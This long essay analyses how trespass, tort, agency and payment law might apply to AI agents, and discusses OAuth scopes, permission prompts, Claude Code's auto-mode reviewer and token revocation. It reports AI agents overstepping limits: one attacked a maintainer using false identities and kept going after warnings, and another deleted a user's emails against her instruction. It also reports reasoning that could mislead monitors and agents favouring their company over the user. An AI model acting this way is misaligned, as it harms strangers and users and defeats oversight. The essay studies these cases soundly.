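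The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to two problems that the company had described in earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. This suggests it could have foreseen something similar. But in a September assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had also built safeguards, which AISI switched off.

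A negligence claim lacks most of what made trespass attractive, because the maintainer would have to prove both carelessness and harm. Even on land, a careless entry, unlike a deliberate one, creates liability only if it does damage. Without damage, the maintainer would lose against both AISI and Anthropic, however careless they had been.

### Employers and cattle

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Forbidding the conduct does not necessarily prevent liability. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a horse-bus company gave its drivers written orders not to obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a rival bus and overturned it. The company was liable because the driver was doing its business, even though he did it badly. The AISI incident fits this pattern well, since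 AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete the task AISI had set.

But an employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and the driver could have been sued himself. Mythos 5 cannot commit a tort under existing law, so there is no tort for which AISI could be liable as its employer. A court could extend the doctrine by asking whether the same act would have been a tort if a human had done it. It would then have to decide who counts as the employer. AISI gave Mythos 5 its task, but Anthropic had trained it. A shopper who asks for a price comparison has far less control over an agent than a bus company has over its drivers, so making the shopper pay for the agent's attack on a stranger would be hard to justify. If the doctrine applies at all, the deployer is the better choice.

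Liability for straying animals does not depend on intent. At common law, a farmer whose cattle wander onto a neighbor's land is liable for the damage they do there, even if the fence was sound. The liability covers only the harm one would expect from such an intrusion, such as trampled crops. It generally does not extend to cats and dogs, which roam widely and usually do little damage. A court could draw a similar line between an agent that loads a few public web pages and one with the tools to attack a network.

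Yet many states in the American West reversed the cattle rule where ranchers grazed their herds on open land, and required farmers to fence cattle out instead of requiring ranchers to fence them in. Which rule made sense depended on who could build a fence more cheaply and which activity the community wanted to encourage. Courts face the same choice with AI agents. *Intel* is closer to fencing out, because under it owners must filter unwanted messages themselves unless the messages cause harm. When an agent creates false identities to get past a human reviewer, it seems fairer to require whoever runs the agent to fence it in. AISI could have restricted its own internet connection at modest cost, whereas volunteers who maintain software cannot investigate everyone who offers them a change. Because this argument depends on costs, it would need to be made again for each kind of agent.

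### Proposals for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold AI agents to objective standards, which means holding the people who design, deploy and use them to those standards. One such standard presumes that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Another requires reasonable care. The proposal would stop a company from escaping liability by handing a task to software that has no intentions. For trespass, however, presuming intent from foreseeability comes close to a negligence standard. It also leaves open how to divide responsibility among the designer, the deployer and the user.

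Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law could impose duties on AI agents themselves without making them legal persons, and that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law. A court could then find that Mythos 5 had violated a duty to the maintainer, which would supply the wrong that the employer analogy lacks. The replays cast some doubt on the design proposal, because Mythos 5 attacked even when it could say that the attack was out of scope. A person or company would still have to pay for the violation.

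For a stranger like the maintainer, the simplest combination would treat the agent's deliberate conduct as the deployer's own, because the deployer chose or accepted the task and controls the tools. The deployer could then try to recover its loss from the developer if the developer had concealed a dangerous defect in the model. This rule would be harsh on a deployer that had taken every reasonable precaution, but trespass is already harsh on careful people who misread a boundary. Adopting it would take legislation or an unusually bold court, since it changes who counts as having acted.

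### What logs and replays can prove

A log can show what an agent did, in what order and with what information. That is often enough to show the purpose of the conduct, as the use of a trained dog showed the officers' purpose in *Jardines*. The false identities and the renewed attempts after a warning suggest that the agent was trying to get the malicious code accepted.

A court cannot repeatedly rerun the hunt in *Ranson*, with better light or a collar on the dog, to test whether the hunters' mistake explained the shot. Järviniemi and colleagues could do roughly that with Mythos 5 by replaying the incident with more evidence that the maintainer was real. The attacks continued however much evidence they added, so a defendant would find it hard to argue that the agent would have stopped if it had known.

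Neither kind of evidence can establish what Mythos 5 believed at the time. Its written reasoning comes from the system whose reliability is in question and may leave out what drove its behavior. Depending on the model tested, between 11% and 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other replays, the model could have never considered harm, or considered it without writing the thought down. Reasoning that looks sincere can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring software would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look justified.

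The replays also differed from the original run. The researchers had replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary before adding any facts. They had also simulated the tools, which some models noticed, and they excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it suspected a simulation too often. A replay can show how often a model tends to do something, but that doesn't establish why it did so in the original run.

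The maintainer would also have to get the evidence. AISI and Anthropic let only a small number of their researchers see the full transcripts, and agreed to share them with METR, an independent evaluator. A private plaintiff would probably need a court order to see them.

Even complete transcripts would mostly be evidence about the agent. To find out what a person intended, a court would do better to look at who turned on internet access before the run began, what they wanted it for, and whether anyone had warned them. AISI's stated reason, that agents needed to download tools, counts against the idea that it wanted an attack. If a company had left the same access on after reading the October reports, its emails about that decision would be better evidence of intent than anything its agent wrote.

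## Payments beyond the user's instructions: who bears the loss

Suppose a user allows an AI agent to buy a coffee machine for up to $100, and it buys one for $150. Trespass law would start from the $100 limit, because an owner's private instructions bind a visitor who has received them. But a payment also involves a shop and a bank or card company that were never told about the limit. American rules on consumer payments generally protect the bank or card company when someone the user trusted exceeds a limit, so the user usually has to seek the extra $50 from someone else.

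### Debit cards

Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments. If a thief uses a consumer's card and the consumer gives the bank adequate notice, the consumer typically loses no more than $500, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). This protection covers only unauthorized transfers. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

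The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of accessing the account. Under the commentary, if a family member or co-worker with permission to make transfers exceeds the authority given, "the consumer is fully liable for the transfers". The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized.

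The regulation does not explain this rule, but the likely reason is that the bank cannot see the private limit. It sees a valid card and PIN, while the consumer chose whom to trust and what to tell them. Without the rule, a consumer could also lend a card to a friend, share the purchases, and then tell the bank that the friend was supposed to spend only $20. The regulation separately excludes transfers made with fraudulent intent by the consumer, but a bank would struggle to prove what the consumer and the friend had agreed.

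Regulation E is clearer than trespass law about who must receive notice of revocation. The notice has to reach the bank, so telling the family member or an AI agent to stop is not enough. The commentary mentions only notice that the person's authority has ended. A customer who tells the bank that an AI agent may spend up to $100 has narrowed the agent's authority without ending it, so the notice may not protect the customer.

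### Credit cards

For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50 or the value obtained, whichever is less. Use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is power the cardholder gave, and implied authority is the part of it the cardholder gave without stating it. Apparent authority is power that a third party reasonably believes someone has because of what the cardholder said or did.

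The $50 cap does little for a cardholder who handed over the card, although it makes this rule look much more generous than Regulation E. Under the commentary, a cardholder who lets someone use the card is liable when that person exceeds the authority given, again until the issuer receives notice. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate, and the bill came to about $5,300. The man said he had told the associate to charge no more than $500 and had written to American Express asking it not to let the account go above $1,000. An Alabama appeals court still held him liable because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card.

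The Second Circuit explained in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991, reproduced on Justia) that Congress set the cap mainly to protect cardholders from people who get hold of someone else's card. The dispute was over $89,025.97 that a pilot had charged in connection with chartered flights. The company that held the card said it had allowed him to buy fuel only for its own flights. It lost because a fuel seller had no way of knowing about that limit.

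A cardholder can also create apparent authority by paying bills without objecting to the charges. In a 2004 case between an architecture firm and American Express, the D.C. Circuit held that the firm had done so by repeatedly paying statements that listed an employee's personal charges. A user who lets an AI agent shop and pays the card bill each month without reading it could end up in the same position.

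Credit cards offer one protection that may help with a single bad purchase. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods the cardholder did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. A user who refuses the parcel therefore has an argument that does not depend on whether the agent had authority to buy. The shop could reply that it sent exactly what the agent ordered.

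### What a legal agent may do

Regulation Z, the credit-card regulation, leaves the meaning of authority to state or other applicable law, usually agency law. Agency law is also the main alternative to trespass as a model for AI agents, and Kerr's test for shared passwords already borrows from it. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that a person is allowed to use a delegated power for fewer purposes than it makes possible, which is also true of a house key.

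Agency law gives an agent more room for judgment than trespass law gives a visitor. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to choose FedEx, because the instruction set no price limit and a reasonable person could have made the same choice. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) adds a $100 limit to the example, in which case an assistant who spends $150 has to pay the extra $50.

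Without a stated limit, the answer can depend on circumstances that nobody mentioned. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. They point out that after an outbreak of bird flu, even a sensible agent would have to weigh a high price against going without eggs. Agency law expects an agent to work out what the principal reasonably wants, and Kolt notes that an agent must sometimes ask. A human assistant would probably call before paying $31 for a dozen eggs.

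Apparent authority protects the shop. Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could disown contracts at will, they would keep the profitable ones and reject the rest, and nobody could safely deal with their agents. Without it, a user could keep a $150 coffee machine if it turned out to be a bargain and blame the software if it didn't.

Apparent authority usually applies when the shop knows it is dealing with someone's agent. If the shop mistakes an AI agent for the customer, a court would have even less reason to let the user escape the contract. Businesses have had little success when trying to deny responsibility for their own software. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

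A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that courts may look for ratification when an AI company has exceeded the authority a customer gave it. If the user learns the price and keeps the coffee machine anyway, a court could find that the user ratified the purchase. The user could not keep the machine and refuse to pay more than $100, because that would ratify only part of the purchase.

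Of all the parts of agency law, loyalty has the weakest counterpart in the payment rules. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the AI company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, so a rule about exceeding permission probably wouldn't cover it, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Wu's presumption, which an AI company loses if it uses a session for its own ends, addresses a similar concern.

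### Who bears the $50

| Rule | Who bears the extra $50 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass as it stands | The user, whose own property is unharmed | A much broader view of harm |
| Trespass as a model for a new rule | The AI company, even if it was careful | A finding that the user lost nothing, because the machine is worth $150 |
| Regulation E | The user, in a dispute with the bank | Earlier notice to the bank that the agent's authority had ended |
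| Credit-card rule | Probably the user, in a dispute with the card issuer | A refused delivery, or a limit that the shop could see |
| Agency law, human assistant | The assistant | Ratification by the user |
| Agency law, AI agent | The AI company, if it counts as the user's legal agent | Terms of service that limit the company's liability |

If the agent had no authority for the purchase, all $150 would be unauthorized, and the user would owe the issuer at most $50 under the credit card cap, which is unrelated to the $50 overspend. But the user would probably have to give up the machine, since keeping it would be a benefit.

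The payment rules settle only the dispute with the bank or card issuer. A user who loses that dispute can still try to recover the money from the AI company. The reason for protecting the bank does not apply to the AI company, because its software received the $100 limit and could have checked the price against it. It would make sense for the user to pay first and for the AI company then to repay the $50. Agency law reaches that result with a human assistant, and it would give AI companies a reason to build in this simple check. The case for automatic repayment is weaker when the instruction was vague, such as "don't spend too much".

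### Is an AI agent a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization, such as a corporation, and an AI agent is neither. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warned that purchases by AI agents could greatly increase what banks owe their customers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) said consumers might have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The association represents banks, which would benefit from that reading, but the regulation's wording mostly supports it.

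If the AI agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the user initiated the payment and no one else was involved, so the transfer was not unauthorized. If the AI company initiated the payment, someone other than the user was involved, but the transfer was still not unauthorized because the user had given the company the card. The user bears the $50 either way.

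The user has a better argument if the AI company never received a means of payment. Suppose the user asked only for a price comparison, but the agent found a debit-card number in an old email and used it. If the AI company initiated that payment, it did so without actual authority, and the user had not given it the card to spend with. The bank might then have to refund the money, provided the user had received no benefit. The outcome is less clear if the card was already on file with the shop. The user could argue that the AI company received only a shop login, and the bank could reply that the login was another "means of access" to the account.

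Prompt injection raises a similar problem. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorized if the person making it obtained the access device through fraud. That would probably cover an attacker who tricks an AI agent into revealing a card number and then uses it to buy things. If the injected text instead makes the agent send the money itself, the bank can argue that the payment came from software the user had trusted with the card. The user is a victim of theft in both cases, and it would be odd if the refund depended on whether the attacker or the agent made the payment.

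### Can software be a legal agent?

An AI agent also doesn't meet agency law's definition of a person. Kolt cites the Third Restatement of Agency, under which a principal or agent must be an individual, an organization, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. Desai and Riedl add that agency depends on mutual consent, which software cannot give. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI agents and agency law, objects on practical grounds that an AI agent has no assets from which to pay damages.

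The threat of liability does not discipline software as it does people. A human assistant who might have to pay the extra $50 has a reason to check the price. Kolt considers whether developers could give AI agents a financial interest of their own, and quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's answer that this would create the conflicts of interest agency law exists to control. Kolt also thinks many failures by AI agents come from a lack of competence rather than motivation. Correcting an agent that misreads a price requires better software, and a fine would not help.

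These objections matter less if the AI company is the legal agent and the software is its means of doing the job. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that this is the only plausible arrangement, with the company fully responsible for what its software does. A company can hold money, sign contracts and respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Stanford Law School noted that some AI companies may find it useful to declare an agency relationship in their terms of service. But those terms can also cap damages, require arbitration or rule out class actions, and few users will go to arbitration over a $50 loss.

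Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents keep a persistent and partly hidden influence over what the agents do for users. Lee calls these companies "shadow principals" because they act less like the user's servant than like a second employer of the agent. For instance, a company might set its agent to complete purchases quickly, since each request for approval loses some sales. If the agent then spends $150 without asking, it has followed the company's wishes at the expense of the user's. Ordinary agency law allows an agent to serve two principals with conflicting interests if both consent, and an AI company could try to get the user's consent through a paragraph in its terms that few users read.

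Lee would adapt agency law to deal with these companies. Desai and Riedl would use it as a list of problems that software should prevent. For example, the duty to keep the principal informed becomes a requirement that the agent report each purchase, and software has less room than a human to disobey it. They also rely on APIs, the channels through which one program makes requests to another. They argue that an AI agent cannot buy anything unless the seller cooperates, so the seller's API can limit what the agent does.

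That works well for a shop with a separate channel for AI agents, but less well when an agent clicks through the ordinary website, as Perplexity's does, because the shop may not know it is dealing with software. Even a well-designed API can enforce the user's $100 limit only if someone has sent that limit to the shop.

### Regulators and card networks

American regulators have so far left these questions to existing law. The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January 2026 that federal agencies had issued no specific guidance on AI agents in consumer payments. In March, the Center for Data Innovation complained in *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that Regulation E has no clear framework for an agent that orders the wrong item or quantity, and that neither Congress nor the executive branch had proposed changing it. In June, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether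 the law was ready for agents' payments that go wrong (Bank Policy Institute, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, still found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents in November. It also reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on September 25 that it was too early for new laws on AI agents. But he warned companies against using agents to escape blame and said that audit trails show what really happened.

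According to the Consumer Bankers Association, card networks voluntarily go beyond the law by promising that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized transactions and by giving them extra rights to reverse a charge. The promise may not cover charges made by an agent that the user trusted with the card, because those charges may not count as unauthorized. The association also warned that AI agents looking for lower fees might pay through newer systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, where customers could have fewer protections. A user who told an agent to find the cheapest way to pay might not realize that they had given up the right to a refund in exchange for a lower fee.

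Payment companies are also building ways to identify AI agents. In April 2026, Visa launched Intelligent Commerce Connect, which Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes as a single connection for verifying agents and issuing them payment tokens. Verification lets a shop confirm that it is dealing with an approved agent, but not how much the agent may spend.

Signed payment mandates are meant to provide that information. A mandate is a digital record of what the user has allowed, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. Google announced a version in September 2025 as part of its Agent Payments Protocol, which, according to State of AI, has more than 60 institutional partners, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. In Google's original design, a user who is present approves the exact items and price before the agent pays. A user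 who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy only when an offer meets them.

If the user had signed a mandate for $100, the payment system could reject the $150 order. If it let the order through anyway, the mandate would help the user more with a credit card than with a debit card. With a credit card, the argument for apparent authority would be much weaker, because a shop that can read the $100 limit has no good reason to believe that the agent may spend $150. With a debit card, Regulation E has no similar test, and its wording would still make the user fully liable, because a spending limit is not notice to the bank that the agent's authority has ended. The CFPB could fix this by treating a limit that the bank can read as notice that any larger payment is unauthorized.

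Mandates will not settle every dispute. A maximum price is easy to write down and check, but a request for "a quiet one that fits under the cupboard" is not. The AI agent may also draft the mandate from the conversation and get it wrong. If a user meant $100 but signed for $1,000 without noticing, the bank would have strong evidence that the user authorized the purchase.

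## OAuth and permission prompts: setting limits and withdrawing them

Most limits that users give AI agents are harder to check than a maximum price. To enforce an instruction such as "only read the messages about my trip", users rely mainly on access tokens, which can limit the agent to part of an account, and permission prompts, which make the agent ask before it acts. These tools also determine how quickly a user can withdraw permission.

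### How a token works

Before OAuth, a program usually needed a person's password to get their data. As *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains, the program had to store the password and could then use far more of the account than it needed, with no time limit. The user could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other program too. OAuth gives each program its own credential, so a user can limit or cancel one without affecting the rest.

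Suppose a user wants an AI agent to read the messages about a trip and put together an itinerary. With OAuth, the steps are roughly these:

1. The AI company's software sends the user to a page on the email service's site, along with a list of the permissions the agent wants.
2. The user signs in there, so the AI company never sees the password. A consent screen names the company's software and the permissions, and the user approves or refuses.
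3. The email service gives the AI company a single-use code, which the company exchanges for an access token.
4. The agent sends the token with each request, and the service checks that the token is valid and covers the request.
5. The token expires after a set time. The AI company may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.
6. The user can revoke the permission, usually from a settings page that lists connected programs.

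An OAuth token is a lot like a license. Its permissions limit what the agent may do, its expiry time limits when, and OAuth even uses the word "scope". Google tells developers that a token for a user's calendar does not give access to the same user's contacts. In one respect a token is better than a license, because a request outside its scope fails and the user doesn't have to sue. But the service can enforce only the permissions it has defined.

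### What Gmail's permissions cover

Google publishes a list of the permissions a program can request for Gmail. The table matches some instructions a user might give an agent with the narrowest permission on that list that would let the agent carry them out.

| Instruction | Narrowest Gmail permission | What else the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| "List everyone who wrote to me this week" | View labels and headers, but not the body of messages | See the headers of older messages |
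| "Suggest what I could delete" | View messages and settings | Read every message, but delete nothing |
| "Delete the old promotions" | Read, compose and send, without permanent deletion | Read any message and send new ones |
| "Draft a letter to my landlord, but don't send it" | Manage drafts and send email | Send the letter |
| "Read only the messages about my trip" | View messages and settings | Read every other message |

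The read-only permission in the second row would have protected Summer Yue, who lost more than 200 emails to an agent she had asked only for suggestions. With a read-only token and no other way into the account, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it ignored her instruction. The fourth row is more surprising because Gmail has no permission that lets an agent write drafts but not send them, though many people would like to check an email before it goes out.

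Google's permissions describe kinds of action and, in a few cases, when a program may act. None limits access by topic, sender, date range or number of messages. The trip agent therefore needs a token that also opens messages from the user's clinic, and an agent that should read five emails can read 500 with the same token. Google could add some of these limits, since a computer can easily check who sent a message and when. A limit such as "about my trip" is harder to check. A hotel booking clearly qualifies, but a sister's message asking to borrow the car that week might not, and an agent has to read it to find out.

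The gap also creates two records of what the user agreed to. The user approved access to all messages on the consent screen but mentioned only the trip when instructing the agent. An AI company could argue that the consent screen defines the permission. *Douglas* suggests otherwise, because the employee's key opened the whole house but he had permission only to feed the pets. Under the CFAA, the company would probably win, since after *Van Buren* a token that opens every message seems to authorize access to all of them.

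### Approving, reviewing and writing rules

Software can also check each action just before the agent takes it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems for doing this, and looked at commercial agents. They found that commercial agents tended to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests: review by an AI model, which users could not always control. Rules that users write in advance, such as "never spend money", might avoid both problems.

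Ting Yan tested that idea in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated AI agent through the same scripted day, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. The agent proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's goals. The other seven went further and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three designs.

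| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 34 | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| An AI model reviews each action and refers some to the participant | 44 | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| The participant writes rules in advance | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Participants who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. They had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They usually agreed when asked, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

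The AI reviewer correctly referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved nearly half of them.

Broad categories partly explain why so few people committed themselves. A rule against all spending would have blocked the airport ride that the day required. But both private-information actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not know that when they wrote the rule, and keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

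Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, even when the participant approved it. But under trespass law, a visitor who asks to go upstairs and is told yes has not exceeded the owner's permission, so a user who approved the lounge pass would have no complaint about the $25. Some of this overreach may also have been welcome. All 31 participants in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes.

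The participants risked none of their own money or private messages, and they supervised only one short, scripted day. The three designs differed in several ways, so the result may not be due to who wrote the rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action remained statistically significant. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, though the result was similar without them. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so an AI company should not take its users' sense of control as evidence that its prompts protect them.

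### Consent fatigue

People who face many requests tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. South expects it to get worse as users of AI agents face thousands of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of consent fatigue, since most of the commands are safe and deserve approval.

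Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that does not explain why they refused less often after seeing more prompts.

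The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A plan gives people something they can judge, such as whether the agent should touch the live database at all. For a trip, users would probably think more about one question on which senders the agent may read than about 40 questions on individual messages.

Consent given carelessly is generally still valid in law. Under the Second Restatement, words or conduct that someone else reasonably understands as consent are as effective as actual consent, so a homeowner who waves a visitor in without listening has consented to the visit. Each extra prompt a user accepts therefore gives the AI company another possible defence, even if the user didn't read the prompt. A court could reject that defence if the prompt was misleading, for example if it described reading all of the user's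 email as "checking your itinerary".

Drawing on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that a person overseeing an AI agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A user clicking through their fiftieth permission prompt has the power and the authority but usually lacks the information.

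### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is Anthropic's response to consent fatigue. A second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those the user did not authorize. Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. In August the company made it the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

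Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. This seems wise given the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly gave poor reasons for thinking that its target was not real.

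The reviewer's instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. If a user asks the agent to "clean up my branches" (separate working versions of the code), the agent may not delete a batch of them, because the user did not mention deletion or say which branches to clean up. A user who asks "can we fix this?" has not given the agent permission to start fixing it. These instructions are a strict version of the rule in § 892A.

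The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a command that can overwrite the project's history. A court would also find such a phrase hard to interpret, though it would have more time to decide.

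In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers saw. It likely prevents more than Yan's automated reviewer did partly because it does not depend on a person to refuse. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The reviewer is never supposed to approve certain actions, including sending secrets or private code outside the user's systems.

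Auto mode mainly prevents damage, so it does less about harmless overreach. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without the reviewer checking, because reading changes nothing. The reviewer would not stop an agent that opened a folder of medical letters while looking for an invoice, even though this would be a trespass under the land model. The reviewer also cannot consent for the user. It can only estimate whether the user has consented, and an unauthorized deletion is still unauthorized if the reviewer mistakenly approves it.

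### Telling a visitor to leave

A user may also want to withdraw permission from an agent that has done nothing wrong. The law on telling a visitor to leave predates computer law, and much of it comes from cases involving ticket holders.

In *Wood v Leadbitter*, reported on vLex, Wood had a ticket to the Doncaster races, but the steward, Lord Eglintoun, had him removed. Wood sued the man who removed him for assault and false imprisonment. According to legalguide.ie's *Licences General*, his lawyers argued that Eglintoun could not revoke the license during the races, or at least not without refunding the ticket price. The court rejected this argument in 1845, holding that a license could be revoked even if the visitor had paid for it, and that Wood became a trespasser once he had notice and a reasonable time to leave.

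The High Court of Australia (1937) followed *Wood* in the case of a racegoer who had paid four shillings and said the racecourse had promised not to revoke his license. The promise gave him no right to stay, so he could sue for breach of contract but not for being thrown out.

English courts have moved away from this rule. In *Hurst v Picture Theatres Ltd* (1915), a cinema customer whom staff had wrongly accused of not paying won his case, and one of the appeal judges said he no longer regarded *Wood* as good law. An English court may now enforce a contractual promise not to revoke permission, so that a customer who behaves can stay until the end of the show. Under an older exception, a landowner cannot withdraw permission from a visitor who owns something on the land, such as someone who has bought standing timber and enters to cut it.

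Many contracts do not mention revocation. In *Winter Garden Theatre (London) Ltd v Millennium Productions Ltd*, a production company had a contractual license to use a London theatre, with no terms on how the owner could end it. The House of Lords held in 1947 that the license was not perpetual. The owner could end it by giving notice that was reasonable in the circumstances, and the company then had a reasonable time to pack up and leave. The company had not shown that it needed more time than it was given.

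How much time a visitor should reasonably get to leave after permission is withdrawn depends on what the visitor has to do. In *Minister of Health v Bellotti* (1944), the British government gave families evacuated from Gibraltar a week to leave their flats, but the Court of Appeal thought that was too short. In *The Canadian Pacific Railway Company v The King* (1931), the Privy Council said that a licensee who has taken on obligations to other people may need "breathing space" to make new arrangements.

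An AI agent has no belongings to remove and can stop in less than a second, so a reasonable time for it to withdraw would normally be very short. Half-finished jobs are harder. Suppose the trip agent has cancelled the user's old flight but has not yet booked the new one. The rule on reasonable time would let the agent withdraw safely, but not finish the booking against the user's wishes. Some users would want the new flight and others would not, so it would help if the page for disconnecting an agent listed any unfinished tasks and let the user choose what to do about them.

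A token works much like the license in *Wood*, because the user can cancel it even if doing so breaches a contract. A borrower might promise a lender that its agent can read the borrower's bank account until the loan is repaid. If the borrower disconnects the agent early, the lender loses access and can only sue for breach of contract.

### Disconnecting an agent at 10:00

Revoking a token takes effect less quickly than it appears to. Suppose the trip agent receives a one-hour access token at 9:50. The user has also connected a second agent, from another company, which is searching the same inbox for hotel offers at the first agent's request. At 10:00 the user decides the whole arrangement was a mistake and clicks "disconnect" beside the first agent's name.

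| Time | First agent, if the service looks up each token | First agent, if the token is self-contained | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | No access, except during a possible short delay | Can still read the inbox | Can still read the inbox |
| 10:51 | No access | No access, because the token has expired and the service refuses to renew it | Can still read the inbox |
| Noon | No access | No access | Can still read the inbox, with a renewed token |

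*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes the two designs behind the middle columns. In one, the computer that holds the email checks each token against a central record, so it can detect that the user has revoked the permission. In the other, the token contains all the information the computer needs. This saves a lookup on every request, but the computer can't detect a revocation unless the service adds another channel for reporting it. The standard requires services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

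Gmail users should be better off, because Google told developers in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) that any attempt to use a revoked token would produce an error. On other services, the wait for revocation to take effect could be much longer than 50 minutes. According to *Access Token Lifetime*, services that pair self-contained tokens with refresh tokens typically let the access tokens last from several hours to a couple of weeks.

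Many users would also expect to disconnect an agent by signing out of their account, but *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that signing out of Google does not affect a program's refresh token. Telling the agent to stop, as Yue did, may not work either. Her message withdrew her permission as clearly as a homeowner's order to leave, but the agent still had access. An agent that works in the user's own browser may have no token to cancel, in which case the user has to close the browser or switch off the agent.

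Revoking an agent's token does not undo what the agent has already done. If the first agent has copied the itinerary to the AI company's servers or placed an order with an airline, disconnecting it from the inbox neither deletes the copy nor cancels the order. The second agent may keep working from a summary the first one sent it, even after the user disconnects both. South warns that chains of agents handing tasks to one another lack clear ways to narrow permissions at each step. It is just as hard to trace such a chain when the user wants to end it.

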